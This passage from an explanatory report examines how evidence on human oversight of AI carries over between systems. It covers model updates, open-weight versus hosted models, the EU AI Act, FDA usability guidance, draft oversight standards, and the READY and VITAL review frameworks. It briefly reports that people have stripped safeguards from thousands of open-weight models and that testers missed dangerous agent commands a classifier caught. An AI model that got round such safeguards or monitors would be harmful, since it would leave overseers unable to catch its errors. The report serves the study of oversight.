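| Skill at the task helps people catch errors | Radiologists | Programmers | – |
| People defer more to advice with an AI label | Mixed results | – | – |
| People weaken a model's bias against a group | Hotline staff, and partly recruiters and bankers | – | – |
| People catch fewer errors as they go on | – | No, programmers improved | Yes, among testers approving commands |

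The evidence is strongest for the finding in the first row. The contrast in the last row may come from the feedback the programmers received rather than from the type of system.

None of these studies had comparable groups of overseers do the same job with a score, a text or an agent. Researchers could do this in hiring, for example, by showing one group of recruiters a score for each applicant, another a written assessment, and a third the report of an agent that had gathered the information itself. They could plant the same factual error in all three.

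*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper from 2026, raises a more basic objection to carrying results over. It argues that reactive oversight reaches structural limits with agents, and that people also need to exercise oversight in advance. Most of the experiments in the seven cases measure how people react to an output. To test a limit set in advance, such as a ban on deleting files, researchers would have to count the harmful actions it stops and the useful ones it blocks. These counts would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the rule instead of the person.

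### When an update makes a test out of date

READY explains when an old result still counts. If an organisation changes only its assumptions, such as the cost of a review or the reliability it wants, it can recalculate the result from existing records. If it changes its definition of a correct answer, it can re-mark the saved answers, provided the records contain everything the new definition requires. But if the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, it has to rerun the agent and repeat the whole procedure.

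READY's results suggest that a new model version is often a material change. In its test on patients' records, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 75.7% of the time on its own, and clinicians would have had to review 21.3% of its answers to reach the target. The later GPT-5.6-Sol was right 73.1% of the time, and clinicians would have had to review 32.5% of its answers, about 50% more. Some of this gap may come from the coarse steps in which models state their confidence, which can make a review rule overshoot its target by a wide margin. Across the 16 systems tested, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (a correlation of −0.12). A hospital therefore can't tell from a supplier's announcement of higher accuracy whether a new version will need fewer reviews.

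These instructions deal with the agent, whereas a test of oversight staff measures how well they catch the old version's mistakes. An organisation could first sort a sample of the new version's errors by type. If the types are familiar and about as common as before, the reweighting formula from the previous section may be enough. If a new type appears, or errors have become much rarer, the staff need another test. A change of staff may also require a new test.

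Burugupalli and colleagues list more changes that should prompt a new check, including changes to data sources, instructions, access permissions and intended use. An organisation that followed such a list strictly might never finish testing. They therefore propose altering systems in known ways and asking assessors, who don't know which alterations matter, whether the requirements should change. With good rules, assessors would ask for more evidence after a serious change but not after a trivial one, though nobody has yet run this experiment.

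### Hosted, downloadable and open-source models

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and customers send it questions. Anyone can download the numbers that make up a trained "open-weight" model and run it themselves. An open-source licence also lets people use, change and share the software freely.

No study seems to have compared how well people oversee hosted, downloadable and open-source models. READY tested models from companies that keep their weights private and from companies that publish them, but it doesn't compare the two groups. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the researchers ran different developers' models in different agent software. Release terms also seem to be a poor guide to how much review a model needs, since the share of answers that needed review ranged from 21.3% to 49.1% among OpenAI's hosted models alone.

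There is little reason to expect release terms to affect oversight directly. Someone who checks an answer on a screen usually can't tell where the model runs, and if two organisations use the same model with the same interface, their staff face the same errors. The words "open source" might affect how much people trust the output, which a label experiment like the Greek one could easily test. Otherwise, release terms could affect oversight only through what they allow organisations to record, change or demand.

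Records are one example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses that nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally. The paper is concerned with misuse, but the same limitation affects research. Anthropic could report that its users approve 97% of permission prompts because it runs the service. No one could calculate this figure for a model that thousands of organisations run on their own machines. But an organisation with its own copy can store every input and output, which can make its deployment easier to study and would have helped the researchers who studied the hotline fault.

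Downloadable models are also more stable, because a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it, while a supplier can replace or withdraw a hosted version before a study ends. This is probably the best reason to think release terms matter for oversight research, although an organisation that never updates its copy also misses improvements.

A finding about people who work with good monitoring software, however, may not hold for people who work without it. Users can easily disable the safety tools that come with an open-weight model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have modified thousands of text models specifically to remove their safeguards. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, so an organisation that runs an agent without such a tool leaves much more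 to its staff.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that oversight of open models happens on the websites that distribute and run them. It warns that restrictions on a model's use often get lost when people upload modified versions. But these websites oversee what the public does with models, and they can't check whether a recruiter has noticed a mistake in an assessment of a candidate.

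Whether a model has been modified matters more than whether its licence permits modification. Once an organisation has retrained a model on its own data, the model may make different errors, so a test of the original no longer covers it. Customers can also adapt some hosted models by retraining them or changing their instructions.

Release terms probably matter most for who can be held responsible. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) predicts that, until late 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether a system has a real human fallback. A customer of a hosted service can ask for a contract that guarantees access to records, notice of updates and permission to publish test results. Someone who downloads a free model usually gets only a licence that disclaims liability.

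EU lawmakers have recognised this difference in another context. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans, in certain circumstances, AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Its explanatory text suggests that providers who keep control of a system through a website might follow up cases of misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

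The AI Act also exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not if they are sold or put into service as high-risk systems. A recruiter therefore can't avoid Article 14 by choosing an open-source model. An organisation that turns a downloaded model into a high-risk system for its own use may become the system's provider under the Act, and would then have to design it for effective oversight as well as assign people to oversee it.

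### What the EU's high-risk class shows

Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The class can include both a score that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that interviews them, as well as systems that mark exams or assess asylum claims. Two high-risk systems may therefore have nothing in common that affects how well people oversee them, in which case a good test result for one is no evidence about the other.

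The EU distinguishes between types of technology when it decides who may assess some high-risk AI systems. Regulation 2026/1744 added a list of codes for the independent bodies that check these systems before they go on the market. A risk score based on a table of data has one code and generative AI has another, while agents come under "emerging" technologies. The codes define which systems a body may assess, but not whether it can accept evidence about one type as evidence about another.

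The AI Act divides responsibilities between providers and deployers, which makes evidence about users harder to reuse. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls their workload, their training and much of what they are accountable for. Even if a provider runs an excellent test with rested, well-trained participants, it could learn little about a customer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet their duty just by telling people that automation bias exists.

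A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must put it through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company with an old system therefore has an incentive to put off a major update, even if it would reduce errors, because the update could bring in the oversight requirements for the first time.

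### How the FDA treats evidence about users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, asks more directly for evidence about users. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers watch representative users carry out every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. The test should use the final design in realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each group of users. Participants should normally live in the United States, because medical practice and language may differ elsewhere. The FDA is treating country as something that could change the results, which makes sense given the conflicting findings for Australian and German passport officers.

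The test has to use the final design, so a manufacturer can't substitute results from another product. It can reuse some evidence from an earlier version of its own device, because the guidance lets it limit a new test to the tasks that a change affects. This works well for an infusion pump with a new button. But an update to an AI device can change which errors the doctor has to catch without changing the screen or the task. A manufacturer that looked only for changes to the interface would wrongly conclude that no new test was necessary.

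The FDA also designed these tests to find faults in a device, and 15 people are too few to measure a hit rate with any precision. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants runs into it is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%

A test with 15 participants is useful to a designer, but even if all 15 catch a planted AI error, the share of users who would miss it could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Burugupalli and colleagues write that guidance from US agencies covers human factors but is less specific about agents, such as which tools they may use and how they hand work to one another.

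### Where the European standards stand

Companies can show they comply with the AI Act by following harmonised standards. These standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the standards were delayed.

The first, EN 18286, is now available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by two European standards organisations, presents it as a standard for AI providers' quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard took effect on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could comply fully without knowing whether anyone catches its AI system's errors.

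The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, became public in August 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists its contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), including a clause called "Testing for automation bias" and others on reaction time, overloaded overseers and situations where nobody can intervene in real time. Much depends on whether the final version of the testing clause requires experiments with people or lets providers rely on instructions. DIN says the draft is meant mainly for providers and applies to every sector, and that breadth makes it difficult to set a single pass mark. Catching 80% of errors might be fine when the errors are spelling mistakes in a report but unacceptable when they are missed cancers.

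DIN reports that the consultation in Germany ran until 7 October. To speed things up, the standards organisations have decided they may skip the final vote on a draft that gets a positive response. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will then deal with any comments in the next version. If experts objected that the testing clause was too weak, the first edition might be published without a fix. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have drafted separate guidance. DIN's page on that draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the comment period.

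### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two extremes that regulators will have to choose between, checklists and tests. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is quick and works the same way for a bank and a hospital. A test would record whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set time.

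*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for employers who use language models in hiring. It includes questions about who is responsible for oversight, at which stage it takes place and whether overseers are "adequately trained" to recognise the risks. An employer that can't answer these questions almost certainly has a problem, but its overseers could still miss most errors even if it answers them all well.

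The experiment with recruiters and bankers shows how that can happen. The participants knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate and that they didn't have to follow it, so an auditor could have recorded that they had the necessary information, understanding and authority. Their decisions still reflected some of the model's bias. With a good checklist, the auditor might also have found that nobody had asked the participants to correct that bias, but a checklist could not have measured how good their decisions were.

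Supporters of checklists can reply that testing every system is unrealistic, because a small company may have no psychologist and too few staff for a test to give a meaningful result. Langer and colleagues worry that unclear requirements could discourage such companies from using AI at all. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

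As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running a test if the answers aren't clear enough. This saves money, but if ineffective oversight looks fine on paper, the organisations that most need testing won't be tested. A regulator could avoid that by also testing a random sample of the organisations that pass the checklist. It would learn how often organisations with good checklist results also have good hit rates, and could then drop the questions that don't predict the hit rate.

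Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. This would keep the standards up to date, but companies would need help interpreting the research, which often conflicts. For example, asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is a popular remedy, but it did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds.

### READY and VITAL

READY replaces part of the expensive test with a calculation. If a person reviews every answer below a certain level of confidence, the success rate of the whole arrangement is

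(share accepted × success rate of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of reviewed answers)

For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, this comes to 70.4% × 83.8% + 29.6% × 90% = 85.6%. Chatrath and colleagues chose the level of confidence using half of their 750 cases and checked it on the other half. An agent passes only if the lower end of its margin of error also reaches the target of 76%. GLM-5.2 had an estimated success rate of 76.2% but failed because the lower end of its margin of error was 72.5%.

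The obvious objection is that nobody measured the 90%. It is an assumption about how often clinicians reach the right answer in the cases they review, and the cases an agent is unsure about may also be the hardest for people. READY partly addresses this by calculating the lowest success rate at which an agent would still pass. For Sonnet 5 it is 67.7%, and for GPT-5.4 it is 80.5%. Suppose an agent is right in half of the cases it refers, and clinicians keep 95% of its right answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones. Their success rate is

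0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

The same clinicians could therefore be good enough overseers for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

These minimum figures also affect how large a test with real clinicians needs to be. If clinicians get 85% of the referred cases right, about 30 independent reviews should be enough to show that they exceed 67.7%, but it would take more than 200 to show that they exceed 80.5%.

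A less obvious objection is that reviewers would never see the accepted answers. With Sonnet 5, about 16% of these would be wrong, which is 11% of all answers, and better reviewers couldn't catch them. READY lets an organisation set an extra limit on severe mistakes, but its clinical test counts every mistake equally, so it doesn't show whether the confident errors include dangerous ones, which a hospital would want to know.

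VITAL helps an organisation decide how much evidence it needs. Burugupalli and colleagues, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or NVIDIA, based it on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. The user gives an agent a score from 1 to 10 for autonomy and multiplies it by factors for how hard its actions are to undo, how hard they are to understand and how they could affect patients. An agent that compares designs for a clinical trial gets

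9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4

This is a "very high" risk, which requires the second-strictest of five levels of checking. Having a human reviewer doesn't lower this initial score. The organisation has to show that the review works, and that the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm.

VITAL is also stricter than most frameworks about evidence from elsewhere. An organisation may use such evidence only if it comes from a system whose configuration, data, tool permissions, workflow and pass criteria are similar enough to its own. The logic is the same as in Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, but the assessor has to judge what is similar enough, and the list of things to compare omits the reviewers' skill and how often errors occur.

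The risk scores are approximate because they depend on factors that Burugupalli and colleagues call illustrative. When they tried a milder set of factors, three of their four examples dropped to a lower category. The trial-design agent's score fell from 30.4 to 17.6, which moved it from "very high" to "high". Two assessors might also disagree about whether an action is "partially reversible". The framework has not yet been shown to catch more failures than ordinary checks do. Its developers plan to test this over 12 to 18 months with three to five systems in at least two organisations, and to measure how often independent assessors choose the same risk category.

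A hospital could combine the two frameworks, using VITAL to decide which of its agents need a full test and READY to work out how good the reviewers would have to be. It would still have to measure how good the reviewers actually are, for instance by hiding cases with known answers among those the agent refers to them.
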